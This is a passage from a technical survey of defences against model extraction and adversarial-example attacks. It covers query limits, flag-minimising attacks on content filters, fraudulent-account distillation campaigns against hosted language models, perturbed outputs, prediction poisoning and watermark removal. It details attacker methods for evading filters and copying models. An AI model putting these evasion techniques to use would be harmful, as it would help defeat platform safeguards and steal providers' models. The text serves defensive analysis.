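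For an attacker with a single account, the limit makes the last two attacks impractical, since they would take about 8 and 44 years. It delays training the reusable digit surrogate by only a week, while probing directly for 100 images would take 500 days. A limit therefore slows direct probing most and gives attackers a reason to train a surrogate instead.

### When a limit costs the attacker enough

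An attacker who uses many accounts may spend more on the accounts than on the queries. If the operator closes each account after 1,000 queries, the digit surrogate needs seven accounts. At $5 each, they cost $35, on top of $3.20 for the queries at Google's 2016 price. If the operator checks identities and an account costs $200, the seven accounts cost $1,400. That would deter someone who wants to get one picture past a filter, but perhaps not a spammer who can use the surrogate for weeks. Also at $200 each, the accounts needed to copy a language model with 16 million queries would cost $3.2 million, which a large company could still consider cheap.

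A query limit works best when accounts are hard to replace, for example because each one requires a signed contract, and when the attack needs a long search for every input. When accounts are free, a strict limit mostly burdens honest heavy users. Under the limit in the table, a shop that receives 5,000 product photos a day would need five days to classify them, while an attacker with 100 free accounts could train the digit surrogate in an afternoon. The operator could sell higher limits to customers like the shop, but an attacker could also buy one.

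Raising the price per query has a similar drawback. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the shop pays about $910 a year. If the operator charges ten times as much, the shop's annual bill rises to about $9,100, while the attacker pays $32 once for the surrogate.

### Counting the queries that a filter flags

All queries cost the same in these calculations. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for systems that look for harmful content. Uploading a holiday photo to a social network costs a user almost nothing, but an upload that the filter flags as pornographic can lead to a suspension or a ban. They propose measuring the cost of an attack as

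cost = *Q*ₜₒₜₐₗ · *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged · *c*_flagged

where *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the extra cost when the filter flags it.

To estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an ordinary one, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at the rules that Facebook and Twitter published in 2023. Facebook barred users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photos in a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations". They conclude that one flagged query is about as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. This is an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about how they filter content.

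They then counted the flagged queries in existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the image's original class as the flagged class. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach an l2 distance of 10 or an l-infinity distance of 8/255. The last column divides the flagged queries by seven, assuming the attacker abandons each account at Facebook's first restriction.

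| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 711 |
| Boundary Attack | l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 549 |
| Sign-OPT | l2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 219 |
| HopSkipJump | l2 | 1,752 | 953 | 137 |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 | 256 |
| RayS | l-infinity | 328 | 244 | 35 |

Attacks that need few queries in total become harder to carry out under such rules. Even RayS would use up 35 accounts to produce a single altered image, although a limit of 1,000 queries a day would not have slowed it down.

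Score-based attacks probably do even worse. They usually start from the original image, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that any security-critical filter would return scores.

### Attacks that avoid being flagged

An attacker can also redesign the search to trigger fewer flags. In the spam-filter example, the binary search between the blocked message at (2, 3) and the delivered one at (3, 0) took five queries, and the filter blocked three of them. If the attacker instead starts at (3, 0) and moves towards (2, 3) in steps of 1/32 of the distance, the filter delivers the first three messages and blocks the fourth. This locates the boundary just as precisely, with only one blocked message.

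That search was short because the boundary happened to be close to the starting point. Locating a boundary to within a thousandth of the distance takes about ten queries by binary search, and the filter flags around half of them. Moving in steps of that size takes up to 1,000 queries but only one flag. An attacker can compromise by taking large steps until the filter flags a query, then going back and covering the last large step in small ones. This takes at most about 63 queries and two flags. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

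This helps much less with probes that estimate the boundary normal. They land on both sides of the boundary about equally often, so the filter flags about half of them, and the attacker can't avoid the flagged side without already knowing the normal. These probes make up most of HopSkipJump's queries, so it has less to gain than RayS, which uses 64% of its queries for binary searches.

The modified RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries in three tests, less than half as many as the original. Another version used the two-stage search and stopped once the boundary was clearly closer than before, without locating it exactly. The original RayS needed 1.77 times as many flagged queries as this version, which also needed 8% fewer unflagged ones, so it was better however heavily flagged queries are weighted.

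Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack took 225 queries per image, 172 of which were flagged, and the modified attack took 311, 79 of which were flagged. If each account allowed seven flags, the original attack would need 25 accounts per image and the modified attack 12. No accounts were at risk in this test, because the company sells the detector to customers who expect to submit such images. The changes to the images, at 32/255, were also noticeable.

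The number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on the platform's rules. Seven violations led to only a one-day restriction, so an attacker who waited out the restrictions and used each account for ten violations would need 18 or 8 accounts. If the platform closed each account at its first violation, the attacker would need 172 or 79.

Avoiding flags takes many more additional queries in l2 attacks. The modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries on ImageNet by a factor of 1.56 but multiplied unflagged ones by about 1,400. Based on the medians in the table, it avoids roughly 340 flags but makes 1.1 million additional queries, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding one flag is worth more than about 3,300 ordinary queries to the attacker. That figure is within the range Debenedetti and colleagues estimated, so it is unclear whether the modification is worthwhile. An ordinary daily limit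 becomes useful again here, because at Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day, one account would need more than 450 days to make 1.1 million queries.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these attacks for counting only flagged queries, which leads them to make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Most earlier attacks counted all queries equally. The paper proposes attacks that can adjust to any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries between these two extremes.

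### Flags and surrogates

Training a surrogate on a filter's outputs also triggers flags, because the surrogate has to learn what the filter blocks as well as what it allows. If half of 6,400 training queries contain blocked content, the attacker triggers 3,200 flags and uses up 458 accounts at seven flags per account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't measure how many flagged examples it takes to train a surrogate, and an attacker might manage with a much smaller share of blocked content.

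An attacker who trains a surrogate on public data risks a flag only when testing a finished example on the target. If 80% of the examples transfer, the attacker triggers one flag for every four successes, so an account allowed seven flags yields 28 successes on average. If only 20% transfer, the attacker triggers four flags per success, and the same account yields fewer than two.

Limiting only flagged queries is much fairer to honest users than limiting all queries, but filters make mistakes. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary photos, someone who uploads an album of 1,000 will trigger about ten flags, enough for a 30-day restriction under Facebook's 2023 rules. The approach also works only if the target has a class that honest users rarely trigger. A service that identifies bird species has no such class, and most language-model requests don't involve one either.

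### Making suspicious users do more work

Another approach, called *proof of work*, uses up computing time by making the user's computer solve a puzzle before the server releases an answer. Dziedzic and colleagues use a puzzle called HashCash, in which the computer looks for a piece of text that, when added to a string from the server and put through a hash function, gives a result starting with *k* zeros in binary. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2^*k* attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check a solution with a single calculation.

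The server sets the difficulty of each user's puzzles by estimating how much that user has learned about the training data. The operator trains a group of "teacher" models on that data and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little when 98 out of 100 teachers choose the same class, and more when they split 51 to 49. The server adds up these estimates for each user and sets harder puzzles for users whose total is higher than an ordinary user's would be after the same number of queries.

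Dziedzic and colleagues tested the scheme against eight extraction attacks on four data sets. They report that it multiplied the computing effort by up to 100 for attackers and by less than two for ordinary users, without making the answers less accurate. If each puzzle normally takes one second, 10,000 queries take an ordinary user 2.8 hours, or at most 5.6 hours with the increase. At 100 times the work, an attacker would need 11.6 days on one computer, but only 2.8 hours on 100 computers.

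The figure for ordinary users applies to those who send randomly chosen inputs of the kind the model was trained on. A doctor who mainly submits scans of rare diseases might face harder puzzles, because the teachers would disagree more often. An attacker who sends typical inputs at random would look like an ordinary user. Attackers who already have such data also need the fewest queries, so the scheme may be weakest against the most efficient attacks. An attacker can also try to choose queries that seem uninformative but still teach the surrogate a lot, though Dziedzic and colleagues found that these two aims conflict.

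The proof-of-work scheme also has to identify users, because the server keeps a separate total for each one. An attacker with 100 accounts can keep each total low, so proof of work doesn't solve the problem of multiple accounts.

### Many accounts in practice

The best public evidence on how attackers use many accounts comes from the *distillation campaigns* that US companies reported in 2026. The alleged aim was to train rival language models, and no company claimed that the operators wanted adversarial examples. But the operators had to get around the same limits on accounts and queries as attackers who do.

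According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude language models. That is an average of about 667 exchanges per account. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns, including one by Alibaba with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

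OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a smaller campaign. The operators tried to obtain the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, the working that users don't normally see. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity by a group of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

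The table shows the approximate averages.

| Activity | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: three companies, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 in total |
| Claude: Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 in one day |
| Claude: Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Claude: Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
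| OpenAI: two days in July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 a day |

If the operators had spread their queries evenly, a limit of 1,000 a day would not have affected any of these campaigns. A limit of about 430 would have halved the queries on Alibaba's busiest day, and only a limit of one would have restricted the activity at OpenAI. Some accounts were much busier than average. Anthropic says Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million of the exchanges disclosed in February, an average of at least 3,400 per account. OpenAI's figure counts only requests that followed a particular extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent many others.

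An attacker who wants adversarial examples could use far fewer accounts. Spread over 4,000 accounts, the 6,400 queries for the digit surrogate come to fewer than two each. A lone attacker is unlikely to run that many accounts but may be able to go through a reseller instead. Anthropic describes commercial resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and serve many customers. One managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic.

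Bans did not stop these networks for long. Just Security reports that new accounts appeared within hours to replace the ones Anthropic banned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported in November that OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

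A limit on each user does little against a company that collects answers from many people's ordinary use. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers.

### How far to trust the accusations

These accounts come from companies that compete with those they accuse. Anthropic also cites the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China. It says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request data and other technical evidence, and in some cases from information from industry partners. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI was also unsure whether a single group was behind all the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says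 actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the extraction attempts were "not necessarily successful".

In July, Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the US allegations had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Defending the technique doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

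The ministry's statement followed a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Some of its dates are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

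The number of accounts the campaigns used matters more for judging query limits than who ran them. The providers can count accounts and requests in their own records, but they still have to judge which ones belong to a campaign.

### What the agencies and companies recommend

The advisory recommends three immediate actions: detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers; and sharing information between AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers, because each may see only part of a campaign. None of these actions lowers the query limit for every user.

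The advisory's detection advice does use query counts, but more selectively. It tells companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. Comparing usage with the subscription matters because the advisory says that the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Under a flat fee, extra queries cost nothing until the user reaches the limit, so a distiller has a reason to use the full allowance.

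Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail the check. The check makes accounts harder for attackers to keep without slowing most honest users. It is less useful against stolen access keys, which Anthropic says the resellers also use, because the account behind a stolen key belongs to a real customer.

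## Coarsening, randomising or distorting the answers

An operator can make each answer less useful to an attacker instead of limiting queries. *Output perturbation* means coarsening, randomising or distorting the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues write the altered answer as *M*(*x*) + ε(*x*), the model's true output plus a change that can depend on the input. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8132 for "cat", 0.1049 for "dog" and 0.0819 for "lorry". The operator can alter this answer in four main ways.

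| Defence | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Cat |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Random noise | 0.78, 0.09, 0.13, or now and then a wrong label |
| Distortion meant to spoil a surrogate's training | 0.8, 0, 0.2 |

The server alters every answer, so these defences, unlike a query limit, work equally well whether an attacker has one account or thousands.

None of these defences can stop label-only attacks without sometimes changing the top class, which gives honest users wrong answers. If the altered answer always keeps the original top class, an attacker can discard the rest and run a label-only attack exactly as before. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) describes this problem in a defence by Lee and colleagues, which adds deceptive changes to the probabilities but keeps the top label. *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes that stronger perturbation does more harm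 to honest users, which makes these defences hard to use where quality matters.

A defence that preserves labels can therefore, at best, restrict an attacker who had access to scores to seeing only labels. To do better, the operator has to make the errors affect attackers more than honest users.

### Returning only the label

How much the operator gains by withholding scores depends on the attack, and withholding them hinders exact recovery most. As described earlier, a linear classifier with two classes takes about 50 times as many queries to extract from labels as from scores. For logistic regressions with more than two classes, Tramèr and colleagues found a factor of about 100. They needed 26,000 queries on average to match more than 99.9% of the target's labels. For a digit classifier they needed 65,000, compared with 650 when they had scores. At Google's 2016 price, 65,000 queries cost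 $32.50.

Labels alone were also enough to copy more complicated models. Copying small neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs. Support vector machines with curved boundaries, which don't produce probabilities, took about 2,050 queries to copy with over 99% agreement.

An attacker who only wants a good surrogate may lose almost nothing when the target returns just its top label. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, trained copies of six image classifiers with 50,000 queries each. Using the top label instead of the full list of probabilities lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy by 0.2%. The largest loss was 23.4%, for the copy of a classifier of 200 bird species, where the full list adds the most to a single label.

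Returning less detailed answers also deprives honest users of information. A doctor who sees only "benign" can't tell whether the model gave that label a probability of 51% or 99%. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, report that OpenAI's interface returned only the top 2% of its probabilities and AI21 Studio's only the top 0.03%. They object that this also makes the models harder for outsiders to examine. Returning only labels is a sensible precaution for a spam filter, whose users don't need the scores, but a poor one for a service that sells predictions.

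### Rounding the scores

Rounding a model's probabilities preserves some information for honest users but leaves most of it available to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attack on multiclass logistic regressions with rounded probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the attack less accurate, but it still far outperformed the best attack that used only labels. BigML already rounded to five places, and Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

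An attacker can copy the spam filter closely even when its probabilities are rounded to two decimals. In the earlier extraction, the filter answered the three queries with probabilities of 0.5000, 0.9526 and 0.9820. Rounded to 0.50, 0.95 and 0.98, these give the attacker weights of 2.94 and 3.89 instead of 3 and 4. On the resulting copy, the shortest distance from the blocked message at (2, 3) to the decision boundary is 1.595. The true distance is 1.6, so the attacker needs only a slightly longer step to get the message through.

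Rounding hinders the attacker more when the model is very confident. The message at (2, 3) has a spam probability of 0.9997, which rounds to 1.00, as do the probabilities of all the messages around it. A score-based search that starts there gets no more feedback than a label-only attack would. The attacker has to start closer to the boundary or probe farther away from the starting message.

Rounding had mixed effects on attacks against decision trees. It gives more leaves the same score, so the attack is more likely to mistake one leaf for another. For two of the classification trees, rounding did not weaken the attack until the scores had only two decimals, but for the others, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to weaken it severely. Rounding had no effect on trees that predict a number, because each leaf returned a different number.

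### Adding random noise

Noise seems more promising, because an attack that follows the decision boundary depends on thousands of labels, and a single wrong one can mislead it. Suppose the server replaces the label with a wrong one in 10% of its answers, independently for each query.

When the attacker estimates the boundary normal, each wrong label gives one random direction the wrong sign. If each label is flipped with probability 0.1, the useful part of the estimate shrinks on average to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its original size, while the random part stays the same size. The attacker can compensate by using 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many probes. For any flip probability ε below one half, the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)².

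Binary search is more fragile, because one wrong label sends it into the wrong half of the interval. HopSkipJump needs an 18-step search for a CIFAR-10 image, and a search of that length gets at least one wrong label 85% of the time. If the attacker makes each query seven times and takes the majority answer, the search uses 126 queries and fails about 5% of the time. The table gives the same figures for other flip probabilities, using the smallest odd number of repeats that keeps the failure rate under 5%.

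| Labels flipped | Extra probes for the normal | Search fails without repeats | Repeats per step | Queries per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 17% | 3 | 54 |
| 5% | 1.23 times | 60% | 5 | 90 |
| 10% | 1.56 times | 85% | 7 | 126 |
| 20% | 2.78 times | 98% | 17 | 306 |

HopSkipJump's first round takes 18 queries for the search and 100 for the normal. With 10% of labels flipped, it takes 126 and 156, or 2.4 times as many in total. By the sixteenth round, which uses 400 probes, the factor has fallen to 1.8. The noise roughly doubles the number of queries the attacker needs. It also gives honest users a random wrong label for one query in ten, which lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to about 86%.

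Randomising a spam filter's labels can defeat its purpose. If the filter randomly delivers 10% of the messages it should block, a spammer who sends the same message ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one copy through.

The operator can stop attackers from averaging repeated answers by fixing the noise for each input, for example by deriving it from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer, right or wrong. But the attacker can get new noise by changing one pixel by one shade, and so can use seven nearly identical images at each step of the search. Estimating the normal takes no more probes than before, because every probe was already a different image. Honest users are worse off, since asking again no longer corrects an error. The operator could give similar images the same noise, but then whole groups of similar inputs would have the wrong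 label, which are the inputs the attacker is trying to find.

### An attack designed for random answers

Repeating every query equally often is wasteful, because some labels matter more than others. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers vary randomly. Their attack assumes that the probability of the original class follows an S-shaped curve along the search line, and estimates the curve's centre, its steepness and the noise level. It sends each query to the point where the answer is likely to be most informative, and stops searching when further queries would outnumber the probes they save. It then calculates how many probes it needs to estimate the normal as precisely as HopSkipJump would without noise.

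The test used a classifier of handwritten digits with randomly flipped labels. The table shows the median change, measured as a root mean square over all pixels, and the number of queries relative to PopSkipJump.

| Labels flipped | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 (0.90 times the queries) | 0.005 (2.70 times) |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 (0.74 times) | 0.007 (2.35 times) |
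| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 (0.73 times) | 0.013 (2.27 times) |

In a test with ordinary HopSkipJump, 10% noise would have seemed to make adversarial examples six times as large. The increase disappears with PopSkipJump, which used about a third more queries than HopSkipJump.

PopSkipJump also tested published defences that randomise the model or its input by switching off random parts of the network, adding noise to the image, or cropping and resizing it at random before classification. Its attack found changes about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same classifier without randomness, and the paper concludes that the defences "offer almost no extra robustness" against label-only attacks. Other researchers had already adapted white-box attacks to get past many randomised defences.

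That conclusion is about the size of the change, not the number of queries. With a lot of noise, one attack could take a million queries, so randomness may still be useful to an operator who also limits queries. The measurements also slightly favour the attack, because the researchers used the classifier's true probabilities to move each result exactly onto the boundary, which an attacker who sees only labels couldn't do. At that boundary, the original and the wrong class are equally likely, so an attacker who wants a reliable error has to go past it.

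The length of the probes is very important. In many randomised classifiers, the label becomes gradually less certain near the boundary, so HopSkipJump's tiny probes return nearly random labels. PopSkipJump's probes are about 1,700 times as long on CIFAR-10 images. Longer probes reduce the noise, but the boundary's curvature limits how long they can be.

An attacker can overcome noise in the scores in the same way. Suppose the spam filter reports its sum with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising *x*₁ by 0.01 raises the true sum by 0.03, and the attacker would have to average about 200 pairs of answers to measure that rise to within 0.01. But raising *x*₁ by 1 raises the sum by 3, and a single pair gives the slope to within about 5%. A neural network's slope changes from place to place, so large steps measure it less accurately and a score-based attacker needs more queries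 to overcome the noise. The attacker needs the most queries when recovering the parameters, because that requires exact slopes.

Adding randomness during training can provide *differential privacy*, which limits how much a model reveals about any one training example but does not necessarily protect the model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, yet anyone can recover those weights with a few queries.

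### Spoiling a surrogate's training

Random errors tend to cancel out when a surrogate trains on thousands of answers. Orekondy and colleagues proposed *prediction poisoning*, a defence that chooses errors to do more damage to this training. It relies on the fact that attackers, unlike honest users, train a model on the answers.

When an attacker trains on probabilities in the usual way, each answer moves the surrogate's parameters in the direction

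*u* = *y*₁*g*₁ + *y*₂*g*₂ + … + *yₖgₖ*

Here *yᵢ* is the probability returned for class *i*, and *gᵢ* is the direction that raises the logarithm of the surrogate's own probability for that class fastest. If the server returns altered probabilities *ỹ*, the surrogate moves in a different direction, *a*. The defence looks for the *ỹ* that maximises

‖ *a*/‖*a*‖ − *u*/‖*u*‖ ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The altered answer must still be a list of probabilities and must stay within a set distance of the true one.

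For example, suppose a surrogate has two parameters, and the labels "cat", "dog" and "lorry" move them along (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The true answer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) then moves them along (1.4, 0). Blending in 30% of the answer "certainly a lorry" gives (0.56, 0.07, 0.37), which turns the update by 24° and leaves "cat" as the top label. Blending in 70% turns the update by 112°, which partly undoes the surrogate's earlier training, but honest users now get "lorry" as the top label. In this example, no answer with "cat" as the top label can turn the update by more than 45°.

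The operator doesn't have the attacker's surrogate, so the defence uses a stand-in network to calculate the directions of the surrogate's training updates. A fixed network with random parameters worked best. The defence finds the single class that would turn the update furthest and mixes it into the true answer. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the weight used in this mix as a way to trade the target's accuracy for security.

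Orekondy and colleagues tested six target models against four ways of training a surrogate. The defence lowered the target's accuracy by 1–2%, and the copy's by 30–53% on handwritten digits and 13–28% on birds. They also report that it multiplied an attacker's error rate by up to 85. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so an increase that large is possible only if the undefended copy was wrong less than 1.2% of the time. Among their undefended copies, only the best digit classifier was that accurate.

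Mazeika and colleagues developed a variant called *gradient redirection*. The operator picks a direction *z* and chooses the answer that pushes the surrogate furthest along it:

maximise *ỹ*₁(*g*₁ · *z*) + … + *ỹₖ*(*gₖ* · *z*), with |*ỹ*₁ − *y*₁| + … + |*ỹₖ* − *yₖ*| ≤ ε

The best answer takes ε/2 of probability from the classes with the lowest values of *gᵢ* · *z* and gives it to the class with the highest, as far as the probabilities allow. In the example, with *z* = (0, −1) and ε = 0.2, the values are 0 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry". The server moves 0.1 from "dog" to "lorry" and returns (0.8, 0, 0.2). The surrogate's update becomes (1.4, −0.2), which pushes the surrogate slightly sideways. The full defence, GRAD², uses the same *z* for every query so that thousands of these pushes add up instead of cancelling out.

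In their comparison, the attackers queried the target with photographs of the kinds of objects it had learned to recognise. The table shows how often each copy misclassified test images when the defence lowered the target's accuracy by one or five percentage points.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, cost 1 | CIFAR-10, cost 5 | CIFAR-100, cost 1 | CIFAR-100, cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 9.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
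| Random distortion | 9.8% | 10.6% | 38.5% | 39.8% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4% | 16.3% | 38.2% | 46.6% |
| Prediction poisoning | 12.6% | 22.6% | 43.0% | 49.2% |
| GRAD² | 16.4% | 23.4% | 43.4% | 53.0% |

Poisoning clearly hurts attackers more than it hurts honest users, and it hurts attackers much more than random distortion does. But the drop in accuracy understates the harm to honest users, because the probabilities change even when the label doesn't. When Mazeika and colleagues limited the total change in the probabilities to an average of 0.1, GRAD² raised the error of the CIFAR-10 copy only from 9.0% to 9.5%. They also trained the stand-in on the attacker's own queries and assumed that the attacker sent all of them before starting to train. An operator whose traffic mixes attackers with honest users wouldn't have a set containing only the attacker's queries.

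*Adaptive misinformation* is meant to spare honest users by giving misleading answers only to queries that look unlike the training data. This works well when the attacker has to use unrelated images. For birds, with a loss of one percentage point in the target's accuracy, it raised the error of a copy made this way from 41.3% to 64.7%, compared with 57.9% for GRAD². It had much less effect when the attacker queried with relevant photographs, as in the table. It can also give honest users worse answers. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the strongest setting lowered the target's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%.

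### How attackers respond to distorted answers

An attacker's simplest response is to keep the top label and ignore the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tried this against GRAD² on both CIFAR datasets, with unrelated query images. Copies trained on labels were worse than copies trained on mildly distorted probabilities, but they were less affected as the distortion grew. The researchers count this as a success for the defence because using only labels raised the attacker's error in most settings. The result also fits the limiting argument that the defence can't make a copy worse than one trained on labels alone unless it changes many of those labels.

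Attackers can also try to restore the original probabilities. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a smoothing attack that queries several altered versions of each image and averages the answers. *QUEEN* (2024) lists two other attacks, D-DAE and partial Bayes. D-DAE identifies the defence and then uses a second network to turn distorted answers back into normal ones. Partial Bayes estimates the true answer from samples that include the answers to neighbouring inputs. Smoothing uses several queries for each training image, so a query limit leaves the attacker with fewer training images. It should also work less well if neighbouring images all get the same distortion.

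These studies judge a copy mainly by its accuracy, but the attack on MetaMind's classifier showed that a mediocre copy can be enough to fool the target. Even against the most effective defence in the table, the CIFAR-10 copy classified 76.6% of images correctly. Poisoning might also disturb the copy's gradients, which would make transfer harder, but a drop in accuracy alone isn't evidence of that.

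### Altering a language model's answers

When a hosted language model returns only text, the operator has no probabilities to round or poison and has to change the words instead. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, discussed earlier for its comparison of six attacks, also tested ten defences. Three monitor queries, three alter the text to make it less useful for training, three hide a watermark in it, and one examines suspected copies afterwards.

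The target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and every surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B. Each attack used 1,000 queries. For each defence that altered the text, Liu and colleagues trained one surrogate on the normal answers and another on the altered answers to the same queries.

Three of the defences are meant to spoil training. ADS uses gradients from a stand-in model to steer the choice of words as the target generates text. DOGe retrains a model's final layer to make the model's text harder to learn from. Trace Rewriting rewrites each complete answer before the user sees it. Without a defence, the surrogates' capability was 57.62% for SeqKD, 63.34% for QEDKS and 57.68% for SODA, and their fidelity was −0.019, 0.142 and 0.043. The table shows the change in capability under each defence, in percentage points, with the change in fidelity in brackets.

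| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.83 (−0.025) | −3.51 (−0.216) | +0.58 (−0.002) |
| DOGe | −1.07 (−0.023) | +0.43 (+0.038) | −0.20 (0.000) |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.34 (−0.005) | −0.78 (−0.052) | −0.59 (−0.006) |

Of the nine combinations, only ADS against QEDKS had a substantial effect, lowering the surrogate's capability by 3.5 percentage points and removing the resemblance to the target's text. Two combinations slightly improved the surrogate's capability. Most of the other differences are under one point, and Liu and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive, so these differences may be due to chance.

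The benchmark is weaker evidence against these defences than the table suggests. Unrelated texts score near zero for fidelity, so the SeqKD and SODA surrogates barely resembled the target even without a defence, and there was little for a defence to prevent. A test with more successful attacks would be more informative. The benchmark also doesn't measure how the defences affect the quality of answers for honest users, so it can't show whether even ADS is worth using.

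### Watermarks and ownership tests

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the operator adds to the answers, hoping that a surrogate trained on them will reproduce it. An ownership test looks for that pattern, or for other similarities, in a suspected copy. *HODA* (2021) explains that such methods prove ownership of a surrogate but don't prevent extraction.

Such proof may help a company sue a competitor that sells a copy. It helps little against an attacker who trains a surrogate to fool the target, because the attacker can keep the surrogate on their own computer, where the operator can't query it. The target receives only the finished adversarial examples, which need not contain a watermark.

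For classifiers, one method returns wrong labels for a small share of queries and later checks whether a suspected copy repeats them. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the attacker also has those inputs, because they are in the surrogate's training set. They instead used gradient redirection to teach a copy a chosen label for a secret image that the attacker had never queried. This worked in what they call ideal conditions, where the defender has full access to the attacker's model during training. No real operator would have that access.

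The watermarks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark gave very unreliable evidence. One of them, Radioactivity, uses a secret key and the preceding words to choose which words to favour, then tests whether a suspected copy favours them too. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong if there were no watermark.

| Surrogate | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on watermarked answers |
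|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |

With the first watermark, the QEDKS surrogates gave almost the same very strong signal whether they were trained on watermarked or unmarked answers, so the signal does not prove that a surrogate was trained on watermarked answers. For SODA, the surrogate trained on unmarked answers gave a stronger signal than the one trained on watermarked answers. A second watermark, ADFP, left no meaningful trace in any surrogate. The third, GINSEW, gave a stronger signal for QEDKS after watermarking, but the SODA surrogate trained on unmarked answers scored higher still.

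Using Llama models, Liu and colleagues also tested whether attackers could remove watermarks by rewriting the answers before training. Translating the answers into French and back raised Radioactivity's p-value from 0.309 to 0.797, close to the 0.901 of a surrogate trained on unmarked answers. However, even 0.309 was too high to be evidence of copying. The translation also reduced the surrogate's capability from 58.05% to 48.62% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.088. Paraphrasing reduced them less, to 56.05% and 0.173.

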